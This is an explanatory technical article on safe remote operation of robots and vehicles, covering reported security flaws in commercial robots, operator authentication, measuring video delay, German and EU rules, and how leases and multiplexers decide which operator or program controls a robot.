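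Three participants finished the task in 33 to 65 seconds without added delay, but took between 72 and 745 seconds with delays of up to 0.7 seconds. A signature would have exposed the altered commands but not the delayed ones.

These groups were tiny and contained no surgeons, so the timings are only a rough guide. The takeover doesn't depend on the timings, but it exploited a weakness in one research robot that Bonaci and colleagues attributed to an oversight. Their measurement of what encryption requires applies more widely. Encrypting the traffic on an ordinary PC used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably raise processor load. They concluded that any robot operated over a public network should, at a minimum, authenticate every packet. A small drone's processor has less spare capacity than a PC, but a delivery robot or a car should handle the extra processing easily.

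The Raven halted whenever it was told to move dangerously fast, so the attackers could also stop it with one forged command and keep it from restarting by repeating that command. Designers therefore have to decide whether a robot should check who is ordering it to stop. For a robot on a pavement, ignoring a real emergency is usually worse than obeying a prank, so a stop button that anyone can press makes sense. A false stop matters more for robots that fall when they lose power. Boston Dynamics warns that changing Spot's emergency-stop settings while the motors are on cuts their power abruptly, which makes the robot drop. Permission to change those settings therefore needs as much protection as permission to drive the robot.

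### Flaws in commercial robots since 2025

Ten years after the Raven experiments, researchers were still finding commercial robots that accepted commands from strangers. Many of the best-documented cases involve Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged and humanoid robots. This may be partly because researchers can afford its robots, such as the G1 humanoid, which costs about $20,000.

Anyone who found a certain web service could see where Unitree's Go1 robot dogs were and watch their camera feeds without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). An attacker could also control a dog if its owner had never changed the default password.

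In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that several Unitree models use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave an attacker complete control of two four-legged models and two humanoids. The researchers said that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. Even a strict login on the owner's console would not prevent this attack, because the attacker never uses the console.

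The cloud service for Unitree's G1 had the same weakness as DJI's and Pudu's. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao wrote in an abstract for the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed that Unitree's cloud would decrypt a G1's key material for any logged-in account without checking that the account owned the robot, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

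Laflamme said that Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* could not confirm which version of the robot's own software, if any, fixed the remaining flaws. It is also unclear whether the 2025 Bluetooth flaw has been fixed. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* repeats a report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch, but this does not show that none exists.

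Robots can also accept messages on their internal channels without checking who sent them. NIST's record *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a channel inside Unitree's Go2 robot dog that accepted programs from other devices on the same network without authentication. Connecting a robot to a shared network exposes such channels, which designers often treat as private.

All of these are demonstrations by researchers. They show that the attacks were possible, but not how often criminals try them.

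### Shift changes, shared consoles and empty chairs

Even a well-designed check can fail when operators change shifts. Suppose an operator's shift ends while the delivery robot is still in the road. If a colleague takes her seat and carries on, the robot keeps accepting commands under the first operator's name, even though the colleague may not have trained on that model. It is safer for the first operator to bring the robot to a safe state before she leaves. The control centre can then cancel her permit and issue one to her colleague.

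The operator's permit shouldn't expire the moment her shift ends, though, because that could stop the robot at the edge of the road in the middle of a detour. The centre can stop assigning her new cases before the end of her shift and let her finish the one she has, within a time limit.

If everyone at a shared console uses the same login, such as "Station 4", the control centre can tell which console is in use but not who is using it. After a collision, investigators would have to work out from the staff rota who was driving. If each operator has her own hardware key and the session ends when she removes it, operators can change places in a few seconds and the records stay correct.

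An unattended console is harder to detect. Spot's emergency-stop service, another watchdog, cuts motor power if a registered program stops checking in. It will catch a crashed program, but a program can keep checking in while the operator is away.

For remote driving, a spring-loaded grip or pedal that the operator has to hold down is better than a timer that locks the console after five minutes, because the timer gives a passer-by five minutes to drive the robot. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to write programs that repeatedly send Spot short-lived commands, so that the robot stops if the program fails. If the console sends those commands only while somebody is holding the grip, the robot will also stop when the operator lets go.

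### When the identity service is down

The service that checks logins can fail, perhaps in the same blackout that strands the robots. If the robots then refuse everyone, they stay where they are, possibly blocking a junction. If they accept everyone, an attacker can get in by knocking out the service.

Permits help during short failures because a robot can check a permit's signature with its stored public key, without contacting a server. An operator who already has a permit can therefore finish her work. A company could issue permits that last all day to cover longer failures, but an operator dismissed at nine in the morning might then still be able to drive the robot at four in the afternoon.

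For longer failures, the company could lock a few emergency hardware keys in a safe that takes two people to open. The permits these keys produce should allow only very limited actions, such as moving one robot out of the road at walking pace, and each use should set off an alert. Alternatively, staff at both ends could exchange a secret by phone or text message, as Bonaci and colleagues suggest. That suits an operating theatre, but not a delivery robot alone on a pavement, because no staff are with the robot to make the exchange.

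A technician can also go to the robot in person. MAVLink's guidance allows an aircraft to ignore signatures on messages sent over a USB cable, so that its owner can replace a lost key. In PX4, removing the memory card turns signing off altogether. Both are reasonable for a drone kept in a locked hangar, but a thief can easily reach a delivery robot, so its makers would need to protect the port and the card.

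Changing keys while the robot is moving is a bad idea, even for its owner. According to one edition of PX4's documentation, the autopilot accepts a new key only over USB. In another edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot accepts one over any link, but requires the old key's signature if signing is already active and refuses any change while the aircraft is armed.

Emergency access is less risky when it only lets people view information. MAVLink suggests that a ground station could display the position of a lost aircraft whose key is corrupted, with a clear warning that the information is untrusted. Someone can then find the aircraft without the ground station having to trust its messages for any other purpose.

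### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will require manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device does not lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement, in the section on protection against corruption, also covers remote devices that communicate with the machine, which would include an operator's console. Manufacturers can choose how to meet it, such as with a login or signature.

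The Regulation also requires manufacturers to take into account misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Sharing a password or leaving a console logged in over lunch arguably qualifies, so a manufacturer could struggle to defend a design that is safe only if nobody does either.

The directive that the Regulation replaces assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The Regulation takes more account of machines that run without one. For example, if a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light. The warning alerts people nearby but doesn't show whether the person at the controls is authorized to be there.

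The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. That clearly covers a stranger who drives a robot into someone's legs, but probably not one who only watches a family through their vacuum cleaner's camera, so the worst of what Azdoufal found may fall outside this rule. Robots that manufacturers place on the market under the old directive before January 2027 can also stay on sale.

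## Checking that the operator sees the present scene

An operator can pass every identity check and still steer by an old picture. To prevent that, the system has to measure the view age:

view age = time the screen shows the image − time the camera captured it

Five steps add to the view age. The camera captures an image, or frame, and passes it to the robot's computer. The computer encodes the frame, compressing it enough to send over the network. The network carries it to the console, the console decodes it, and the monitor shows it at the next refresh. Engineers call the total delay "glass-to-glass latency", after the glass of the camera lens and the screen.

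In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured this delay on a remotely driven research car in Luxembourg. They put a small light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, then timed the gap between the light coming on and the sensor detecting it. Over a commercial 5G network, the delay averaged 193 milliseconds.

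| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Encoding and other processing in the car | 39 ms |
| Network | 15 ms |
| Decoding and other processing at the console | 11 ms |
| Display | 8 ms |

The researchers could not measure the camera's delay directly, so they calculated the 120 milliseconds by subtracting the other steps from the total. Even so, the network's share was small. Using 4G instead of 5G raised the median delay only from 190 to 202 milliseconds, so a company that wants to reduce the delay might gain more from a faster camera than from a faster data plan. However, the car stayed parked in the open throughout, and a moving car may get a much less steady signal.

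### Why averages and connection lights mislead

A system with an average view age of 0.2 seconds can still have dangerous freezes. Suppose an operator drives for ten minutes with a steady view age of 0.2 seconds, except for one three-second freeze. During the freeze the age climbs to 3.2 seconds, and a robot moving at 4.5 metres per second covers 13.5 metres. The ten-minute average rises only to about 0.208 seconds. The 99th percentile, which the view age stays at or below 99 percent of the time, doesn't change because the freeze takes up only half a percent of the drive.

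A console that records the delay only when a new frame appears will miss a freeze, since no frames appear during it. The console should keep calculating the age of the displayed frame and record the longest freeze as well as the average.

A green "connected" light doesn't prove that the picture is live either, because video and commands often travel as separate streams, as they did in the Luxembourg car. If the camera program crashes, the robot and the console can keep exchanging check-in messages over the command stream, so the light stays green while the picture is frozen.

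### Two ways to measure the view age

The camera's capture time comes from the robot's clock and the display time comes from the console's, so subtracting one from the other works only if the clocks agree. The two machines can estimate the difference by exchanging messages. The console notes the time t1 when it sends a message. The robot notes the time t2 when the message arrives and t3 when it replies, and the console notes the time t4 when the reply arrives. Then:

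offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

view age = display time − capture time + offset

The offset is how far the robot's clock is ahead of the console's. The formula assumes that the message and the reply take equally long. If they don't, the estimate is wrong by half the difference:

error = (delay to the robot − delay back) ÷ 2

Suppose the robot's clock is 500 milliseconds ahead, the message takes 20 milliseconds to reach the robot and the reply takes 80 to return. The formula gives an offset of 470 milliseconds, which is 30 too few, so a picture that is 250 milliseconds old appears to be 220 milliseconds old. Errors in this direction are dangerous because they make the picture seem newer than it is. They are probably also the more common kind, because a robot sends far more data than it receives and its replies may queue behind its video. The error can't exceed half the total travel time,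 which is 50 milliseconds here. To be safe, the system can add that amount to every age it calculates.

Satellite clocks avoid the problem if the receivers have a clear view of the sky. With GPS receivers at both ends, Provost and colleagues kept their clocks within about 13 microseconds of each other. Their earlier system used a network time server and was sometimes wrong by as much as 4 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for a view age of 200 milliseconds.

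Where the software reads the time matters more. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, wrote the time into a small block of pixels in each frame before encoding it. This stamp gives the time when the software sent the frame, and the console reads it before the monitor displays the frame. On the Luxembourg car, a stamp like this would have missed the camera and display delays, about 128 of the 193 milliseconds. A designer can measure those delays once with a light and a sensor, then add them to every reading.

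The second way to measure the view age needs only one clock. The robot numbers each frame and remembers when it captured it. Every command from the console carries the number of the last frame shown on the screen, and the robot calculates:

age = time the command arrives − time the robot captured that frame

For example, suppose the robot captures frame 3,000 at 10.000 seconds on its own clock. The frame appears on the operator's screen 250 milliseconds later. After another 20 milliseconds she moves the control, and her command takes 60 milliseconds to reach the robot. It arrives at 10.330 seconds, so the robot calculates an age of 330 milliseconds. This is longer than the view age because it includes the command's travel time, so it is more useful for deciding whether the robot should execute the command.

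The method fails if the console sends the number of a frame that the operator never saw. This can happen if the display program hangs while the rest of the console goes on receiving new frames. Consoles do lock up, as one did before an uncrewed aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. The display program should therefore supply the number after it has drawn the frame, and the number should be inside the signed part of the command.

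Neither method includes the time the operator takes to react. Suppose a child steps off the kerb in front of the robot. The video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, she takes 700 to react, and her command takes 60 to reach the robot:

4.5 m/s × (0.25 + 0.70 + 0.06) s = about 4.5 metres

The robot has travelled 4.5 metres since the camera captured the child's first step, and has not yet begun to brake. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 3.4 metres. A driver on board with the same reaction time would have started braking 1.4 metres sooner.

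### Frozen, replayed and mixed-up video

The operator can detect a simple freeze because the frame number stops rising. The number keeps rising, though, if the camera has died and the robot's software keeps resending the last image with a new number and time. A running clock in the corner of the screen can make this kind of freeze harder to notice. A clock drawn by the console shows only that the console is working. If the robot's software draws the clock on each outgoing frame, the clock shows that this software is working, but the image underneath may be an hour old.

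The robot can catch this fault by comparing successive images before it adds a clock to them. Images from a working camera almost always differ slightly, even when nothing in front of it moves, because the sensor adds random noise. Several identical images in a row suggest that the camera has stopped. The robot also has to compare the images before encoding them, because encoding can smooth the noise away.

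A check for noise and movement won't catch a recording, because a recording contains both. If the robot signs its frames with the session key, as the console signs its commands, the console will reject a recording from an earlier session. Signing doesn't help if the recording enters before the robot signs the frames, for instance because a technician left a test program feeding sample video into the camera's channel.

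A physical test can catch that. Before the handoff, the console chooses a random pattern of flashes, the robot blinks it with a small lamp in view of the camera, and the console checks the video for the pattern. An old recording is very unlikely to contain a pattern that the console just chose. The test also measures the delay, much as the light did in Luxembourg. It covers only cameras that can see a lamp, and an attacker who controls the robot's software could add the flashes to fake video.

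Frames can also arrive in the wrong order, so that a cyclist on the screen jumps backwards. The console should discard any frame with a lower number than the one it is showing. Many video programs hold incoming data briefly to sort it, which fixes the order but makes the picture slightly older.

With several cameras, each frame needs a label naming the robot and the camera. Otherwise the console might show one robot's front view beside another's rear view, or swap left and right. Even correctly labeled views may not match in time. If the front picture is 0.8 seconds older than the side picture, a cyclist overtaking the robot may have left the side picture but not yet appear in the front one. The console should compare the capture times of all the views and use the oldest to judge how current the whole display is.

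### How delay affects driving

Other measurements of video delay are close to those of Provost and colleagues. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 milliseconds over 5G, from 100 readings that the researchers took by filming two running clocks. They used the same vehicle setup as Provost and colleagues, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match from a different setup would be. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that most readings fell between 150 and 160 milliseconds. The paper then adds about 20 milliseconds for 5G, but it also lists transmission as part of what it measured, so the total is a little unclear.

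It is harder to establish whether people can drive well with such delays. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, overtaking and traffic lights. The simulator delayed the car's response by 50 or 150 milliseconds. Steering and braking were slightly sharper at 150 milliseconds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students did not report a higher workload.

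That is somewhat reassuring about a delay of 150 milliseconds, but a study of 29 people can easily miss a modest effect. An earlier simulator study by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval, on roads between towns, found more sharp steering at 150 milliseconds than at 50, and more still at 250. Real systems can also be slower. In Luxembourg, the operator saw the result of turning her steering wheel about 500 milliseconds later, and the car's slow steering mechanism caused over half of that delay.

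A delay of 500 milliseconds clearly impairs driving. Musicant and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Brudnak in which it cut drivers' speed by 30 percent and more than doubled their deviation from the intended path. A predictive display, which draws the vehicle's estimated present position over the delayed picture, reduced that deviation by 35 percent. In the students' experiment the same kind of aid made no difference, perhaps because a delay of 150 milliseconds left little to correct.

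Software can be less tolerant of video delay than people are. Khalil and Kwon had a program steer a simulated car at 30 km/h, using only delayed video to find the lane. They ran 30 drives at each of six settings.

| Added video delay | Added command delay | Measured video delay (median) | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | None | 136 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | None | 211 ms | 50% |
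| 225 ms | None | 287 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | About 211 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | About 287 ms | 10% |

The program steered by lane lines the car had already passed, overshot, and then corrected too far the other way. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of delay. Their results suggest it began earlier, since half the drives had failed at 150 milliseconds of added delay, and the steepest fall came between 75 and 150.

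These numbers show that command delay makes a given video delay more dangerous, so a limit on video delay alone is not enough. They are not a limit for human drivers, who can slow down or look further ahead.

Both experiments kept the delay constant, so drivers had a chance to get used to it. On a real network, the delay changes from moment to moment. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, describes long and variable delay as an unsolved problem.

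### Germany's remote-driving ordinance

German law limits the sum of the two delays. The country's remote-driving ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It counts video delay from the capture of an image to its complete display, and command delay from the operator's controls to the vehicle's actuators, the devices that work the steering and brakes. Together they may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the operator slows down:

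adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay

At a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h to cover the same 2.8 metres during the longer delay as it did during the shorter one. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 40 km/h, the console repeats the calculation from that speed and gets 32 km/h. Read literally, the rule keeps lowering the speed for as long as the delay stays at 0.25 seconds.

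By this measure, the Luxembourg car would slightly exceed the 0.2-second limit. Its 193 milliseconds of video delay and roughly 35 of command delay add up to about 228, which would reduce 50 km/h to about 44. The 270 milliseconds that Provost and colleagues attribute mainly to the steering mechanism don't count, because the legal measurement ends when the command reaches the actuators. A car could therefore meet the limit while its driver still waits nearly half a second to see it respond.

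The operator must slow the car herself. Her console must alert her by sight, sound or touch when the delay passes 0.2 seconds, and must show her the current delay, the car's path and a stopping distance that allows for the delay. The car may never exceed 80 km/h under remote control.

For cars and light vans, the forward view must be at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. The picture must let the operator identify fixed and moving objects even in the dark. Sound from around the vehicle must not arrive later than the picture. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must test the cameras every day before driving starts.

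The ordinance also requires backups for the data link. The keeper must submit a map of network coverage and bandwidth for the proposed area and explain how it measured them. The authority must check whether remote driving is suitable in places where reception may be poor, such as tunnels and streets between tall buildings. The keeper must store the delay and available bandwidth throughout every remote drive.

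Frozen video can go undetected under the delay rules. The official measurement for each image ends when the image appears, so a console could follow the definition and record nothing unusual during a three-second freeze. The vehicle must also detect failures of systems that matter for driving, which would presumably include a frozen camera, but the ordinance doesn't specify how to detect one.

### When the picture is too old

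The danger of a delay depends on how far the robot moves during it, so no single limit suits every robot. *Transmission line latency*, from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, allows 200 milliseconds for video and 50 for commands on a small tow truck that never exceeds 5 km/h. In the combined 250 milliseconds, the truck would travel up to 35 centimetres, while a vehicle at 80 km/h would travel 5.6 metres.

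The robot should enforce the limit itself, since the console may be the part that has failed. If commands carry frame numbers, the robot can do this without querying the console. If the age is moderately over the limit, the robot should slow down. Suppose the delivery robot's designers allow 4.5 metres per second at a calculated age of 330 milliseconds. If the age rises to 500 milliseconds, the robot can slow to about 3 metres per second and will still cover only 1.5 metres during the delay.

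The robot should reject a command to drive or steer if the picture the operator was responding to is older than some higher limit, perhaps one second. If the robot's watchdog counts only accepted commands, half a second of rejections will then make the robot brake. The robot should still obey a command to brake or stop, however old the picture was.

Once the robot has stopped, a single fresh frame should not be enough to restart it. The robot can wait until the age of the video frames has stayed below the limit for several seconds and the operator has confirmed looking at the scene again. Khalil and Kwon also check for old frames at the operator's end and brake the car if the problem persists. This check is useful as a second layer, but the command to brake has to cross the same network that may have delayed the video.

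### What a fresh picture leaves out

Even a live picture can miss a child standing beside the robot's front wheel if she is below the view of every camera or hidden by mud on the lens. Short-range sensors around the wheels can cover some of these blind spots, and the robot should not move off if they detect something that the operator can't see.

Distances are also harder to judge on a flat screen. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) lists depth, speed and acceleration among the things remote drivers misjudge, partly because they can't feel the vehicle move. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), the screens gave drivers some help by showing the car's planned path, with an extra metre marked on each side as a margin for hazards such as the opening door of a parked car.

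Hans and Adamy studied 25 trainees who drove Vay's cars remotely on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board. Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers intervened 183 times because the trainee had reacted wrongly or not at all. This happened about once every 78 kilometres. Typical mistakes included braking late for traffic signs. Interventions were most frequent during a trainee's first 200 kilometres and became rarer with practice.

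The count excludes technical failures, so these were mostly errors by people whose equipment was working. We can't tell how many the screen caused, because nobody recorded how often the same trainees made such mistakes from the driver's seat. Hans also works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that training solves the problem.

An operator also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the robot, what it is doing and what will probably happen next. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) point out that a remote operator gets this mainly by sight. A crowded screen can therefore hinder her. Wolf and Diermeyer had nine experts rate 57 kinds of information for each stage of an exchange, and used the ratings to design a display that shows less while the vehicle is driving itself.

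An operator who has just accepted a request also did not see what led up to it. The interface that Tener and Lanir designed shows her road signs the vehicle has already passed. A console could also replay the ten seconds before the robot stopped, which might show, for example, that a child by the wheel had been chasing a ball. Because the replay shows an old scene, the console should label it clearly, keep the live view beside it, and block driving commands until the replay closes.

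## Deciding whose commands the robot obeys

Suppose the operator at the skip has passed every identity check and has a live picture. The robot's own planner is still running, a supervisor in the control centre has also logged in, and a technician is walking towards the robot with a tablet. All four could send valid commands that conflict with each other.

The usual remedy is to allow each resource only one control owner at a time. A resource is any part of the robot that can take commands separately, such as an arm, a camera or the wheels. Other people and programs may read the robot's data and ask for control, but the robot rejects their motion commands.

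Ownership is separate from identity, which a login shows, and from permission, which a permit shows. An operator might have permission to drive 200 robots and own none of them at the moment. Some systems blur this distinction. MAVLink identifies each drone and ground station by a number from 1 to 255, and ground stations conventionally use numbers near the top of that range. If two stations keep the same default number, the aircraft can't tell them apart, so giving control to one gives it to both.

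Legal responsibility can depend on more than who had control at the time of an accident. Suppose the operator returns control while the robot is still in the road, and two seconds later it hits a cyclist. The software had control at the moment of the collision, but an investigator would also want to know why the operator returned control there and why the console allowed it. A log records who had control and when, and a court or regulator has to decide what that means for responsibility.

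### How Spot's leases work

Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how the company's robot Spot enforces single ownership with leases. A program that wants to move the robot must first acquire a lease, which it can do only if nobody else has one. It then sends regular check-ins to keep the lease and attaches a version of the lease to every command. When it has finished, it returns the lease so that the next program doesn't have to wait for it to time out. Programs that only read data, such as camera images, don't need a lease.

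A person or program can also take a lease by force while someone else is using it. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who knows what they are taking control from. A program that took leases by force whenever a request failed would defeat the purpose of leases, because two such programs could take the robot from each other indefinitely.

If an owner stops checking in for long enough, its lease becomes stale. Another program may then acquire the robot, but until one does, the old owner can reconnect and resume control. This is useful when the network drops briefly. It is less suitable after a ten-minute outage, so the system should repeat the view check before letting a reconnected operator drive.

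Stale leases can also cause an unintended handback. The robot's autonomy is a program that can acquire a lease like any other. If its developers make it try every few seconds, it will get the lease soon after the operator's link fails, and the robot may drive off although nobody returned control. The autonomy should therefore wait until the operator, or somebody else with permission to do so, explicitly returns control. Emergency routines, such as a drone's low-battery landing, need an exception.

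### A late command after the handback

Each Spot lease carries a sequence of numbers. The first, the root number, goes up whenever the robot issues a new lease. Further numbers show how the owner has passed the lease on and which command is newest. To compare two sequences, the robot reads them from left to right until it finds a difference, and the sequence with the higher number at that position is newer. In Boston Dynamics' example, [6, 1] is newer than [5, 13] because 6 is higher than 5.

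This rule would stop an old command from moving the delivery robot after the handback. In the example below, the operator has lease 8 and the network delays one of her commands by six seconds.

| Time | What happens | Newest sequence on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The console sends [8, 41], "forward at 1 m/s", and the network delays it | [8, 40] | Nothing arrives |
| 0.4 s | [8, 42], "stop", arrives | [8, 42] | The robot stops |
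| 3.0 s | The operator returns lease 8 | [8, 42] | The robot stays still |
| 5.0 s | The autonomy acquires lease 9 and sends [9, 1] | [9, 1] | The robot drives itself |
| 6.0 s | [8, 41] finally arrives | [9, 1] | The robot rejects it, because 8 is lower than 9 |

The operator sent the old command from her own console when she was entitled to, so its signature is correct. A limit on the age of commands would also catch it, but that check depends on clocks, while this one only compares whole numbers. If the command had arrived after one second, while she still owned the robot, the robot would have obeyed her later command to stop instead, because 41 is lower than 42.

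The robot should retire lease 8 as soon as she returns it, because the autonomy's first command comes two seconds later. Suppose the late command were number 43, sent just before she returned control, and it arrived at 4.0 seconds. Lease 9 would not exist yet, and 43 is higher than 42, so a robot that only compared numbers would accept the command and move.

A command can also be delayed inside the robot. If the motion controller keeps a queue, it might accept a command at 2.9 seconds and carry it out at 3.1, after control has returned. Clearing the queue at every change of owner prevents this.

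When Spot rejects a command, its reply includes the reason, the current owner and the newest lease. A good console would translate this into plain words, such as "the robot is driving itself again". An operator who sees only that her controls have stopped working may assume the link is bad and keep trying.

### Restarts, delegation and separate limbs

The comparison works only if the numbers keep rising. Suppose the delivery robot restarts and its counter goes back to 1. The next owner gets lease 2, so an old command with lease 8 looks newer. Spot's leases therefore also carry an epoch, a label for one run of numbering, and the robot compares sequences only within the same epoch. If the robot starts a new epoch at each restart, it rejects any command from before the restart, however high its number.

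An owner can delegate work to another program with a sub-lease, which adds a number to the sequence. In Boston Dynamics' example, an application takes control from the tablet and delegates it to Spot's navigation program, which delegates it to the service that moves the robot. If somebody then sends a command from the tablet, the robot rejects it as old. Only the program that first acquired the lease should return it, because a navigation program that returned it at the end of a route would leave the application without control of the robot.

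Spot's leases can also cover part of the robot. The parts form a tree, with the whole body at the top and the arm, gripper and mobility (the legs) beneath it. Whoever owns the body owns everything below it. Most programs ask for the whole body, but separate leases would let an operator open a door with the arm while the navigation program kept control of the legs.

Splitting control of a robot this way can be risky. The arm and legs both affect the robot's balance, so if they are controlled separately and the legs start walking while the gripper is holding a door handle, the robot may fall over. Separate control suits parts that barely affect each other, such as wheels and a camera.

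A handback can fail if it leaves out a resource such as the camera. In *Mission-driven gimbal control*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a user reports that a drone's camera mount ignored the commands in its flight plan because nobody had primary control of the mount. The mount worked when the user acquired control from the ground station and moved the camera manually. This is one person's account of one setup, but the same thing could happen to any robot with several resources. If the autonomous system regains control of the wheels but not the camera, the robot may drive on with the camera pointing wherever the operator left it.

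### MAVLink's operator-control messages

The MAVLink project is developing its own way to decide which ground station controls a drone. The protocol's older message, which carried a plain-text password, let a station request or release control, and the drone could refuse a request if another station already had control. But the drone had no MAVLink message to tell that other station about the request.

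The newer messages fill this gap. In MAVLink's *Dialect*, which lists proposed additions to the format, the aircraft broadcasts the number of the station in control about once a second and whenever control changes. Every station, including one that has just connected, can therefore tell which station is in control. The aircraft answers commands from any other station with a reply meaning "not in control", which a console can distinguish from an ordinary failure.

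Suppose station A is flying the aircraft and station B requests control. If A has allowed automatic takeover, B gets control at once. If not, the aircraft refuses B and forwards the request to A. A's pilot can then release the aircraft or permit a takeover. If the pilot permits a takeover, B has ten seconds to ask again before A's station withdraws the permission. Permitting a takeover is the better choice in flight, because a release leaves no station in control until B's next request arrives.

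An earlier edition of MAVLink's *Dialect* allowed only one owner. The newer edition lets an aircraft accept most commands from several stations, though only the main one may steer it by hand. One person can then fly while another manages the route. The aircraft starts its lost-link routine only if every owner disconnects, so if the pilot's station drops out while a colleague's stays connected, the aircraft still counts as connected. It would need a separate timeout on the manual controls to detect that the pilot's station had dropped out.

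The ownership rule applies only to ground stations, which matters for a handback because the aircraft still accepts commands from its own components. These include a companion computer, which often runs a drone's more advanced autonomy. If a pilot takes over by hand while that computer is still sending commands, the rule doesn't block those commands, and the developers have to stop them some other way.

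Second, the broadcast includes the owner's number but no number for the grant. Suppose station 255 controls the aircraft, hands it to station 254 and later gets it back. A command left over from 255's first turn would pass the ownership test, because 255 is the owner again. With numbered leases, 255's first turn might be lease 8 and its second lease 10, so the aircraft would reject the old command. MAVLink's optional message signatures also catch many old commands.

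### Developers' doubts and the present status

In *development.xml*, a proposal to bring these messages into the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, the developer peterbarker wrote, "I'm not sure the messages are fit for purpose." The main objection was that some functions should only ever have one user at a time, such as streamed position commands, which continually tell the aircraft where to go. If two stations streamed different positions, the aircraft could fly back and forth between them. MAVLink's newer edition partly meets this objection by reserving manual control for the main station.

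Davidsastresas (2025), who added the messages to the ground-station program QGroundControl, also noted that the protocol isn't meant to provide security and assumes that the operators are in contact and cooperating. That is reasonable for a survey team standing in the same field. But in a control centre with hundreds of operators, two people who don't know each other may want the same aircraft, so the company would have to add identity checks and a way for operators to contact each other.

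The QGroundControl addition shows pilots which station is in control, whether it is theirs, and whether another station can take over without permission. QGroundControl's developers accepted it in May 2025, but the messages are still works in progress, and MAVLink advises against including them in production software.

Until they are finished, companies have to build something themselves. A reply in the PX4 forum thread *Multiple instances of QGC for a single drone* tells a user who wants several stations on one aircraft to add access control, either on the ground or in the autopilot. It also suggests a simpler arrangement: one main station forwards the aircraft's data to the others but doesn't pass their messages back, so they can't fly the aircraft. However, no other station can then take over if the main one fails.

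### Passing an aircraft between control stations

A fixed-wing aircraft may need to change stations in flight because it is leaving the range of one antenna or a pilot's shift is ending. MAVLink messages can transfer ownership, but the pilots should coordinate a safe handover by other means, such as a phone call.

A safe handover requires more than settling who is in control. In the 2006 crash near Nogales, the pilot's console locked up and he switched to a second one. A lever on that console was in the position that cut off fuel, so the engine stopped as soon as the console took over. The transfer of control had worked, but the second console's controls were set for something else.

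A safer order is for the receiving pilot to connect first as a viewer, check the picture, and set every control to match the aircraft. The console can compare its lever positions with the aircraft's settings and block the transfer if they differ. The first station stays in control until the aircraft has confirmed the second as its owner, so the first is still flying the aircraft if the second fails during the checks. Both pilots say aloud who has control.

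### When a silent joystick gives control away

Many robots use a priority multiplexer instead of leases. This program receives commands from several sources and passes on those from only one source at a time. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of open-source robot software, the twist_mux package does this for speed commands. Each source has a priority and a timeout, and the multiplexer chooses the highest-priority source that has sent a command within its timeout.

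Suppose the joystick has priority 100, the planner has priority 10, and the joystick's timeout is half a second. While the operator steers, the multiplexer passes on her commands and ignores the planner's. This is handy in a laboratory, where an engineer can grab the joystick to stop the robot hitting a chair, then let go and have the planner take over again half a second later.

On the road, the same behaviour is dangerous. The operator has taken the delivery robot off the kerb and is halfway past the skip when her console freezes. Half a second after the joystick's last message, the multiplexer stops treating it as live and switches to the planner. The robot sets off along the planner's outdated path, although nobody has returned control.

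The watchdog from the link-failure example may not help. If it sits after the multiplexer, it keeps receiving valid commands from the planner. A watchdog has to specifically monitor the current owner's messages.

The opposite fault is only a nuisance. Some joysticks keep sending messages when nobody is touching them. Their zero-speed commands hold the top priority, so the robot stands still and the planner can't resume until somebody unplugs the joystick.

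A latch solves both problems by keeping the robot under manual control from the first joystick command until the operator explicitly returns control to the autonomous system. If joystick commands stop arriving before then, the robot stops. A multiplexer is still useful under the latch for choosing between two inputs from the same party, such as the operator's joystick and a path she has drawn on the screen.

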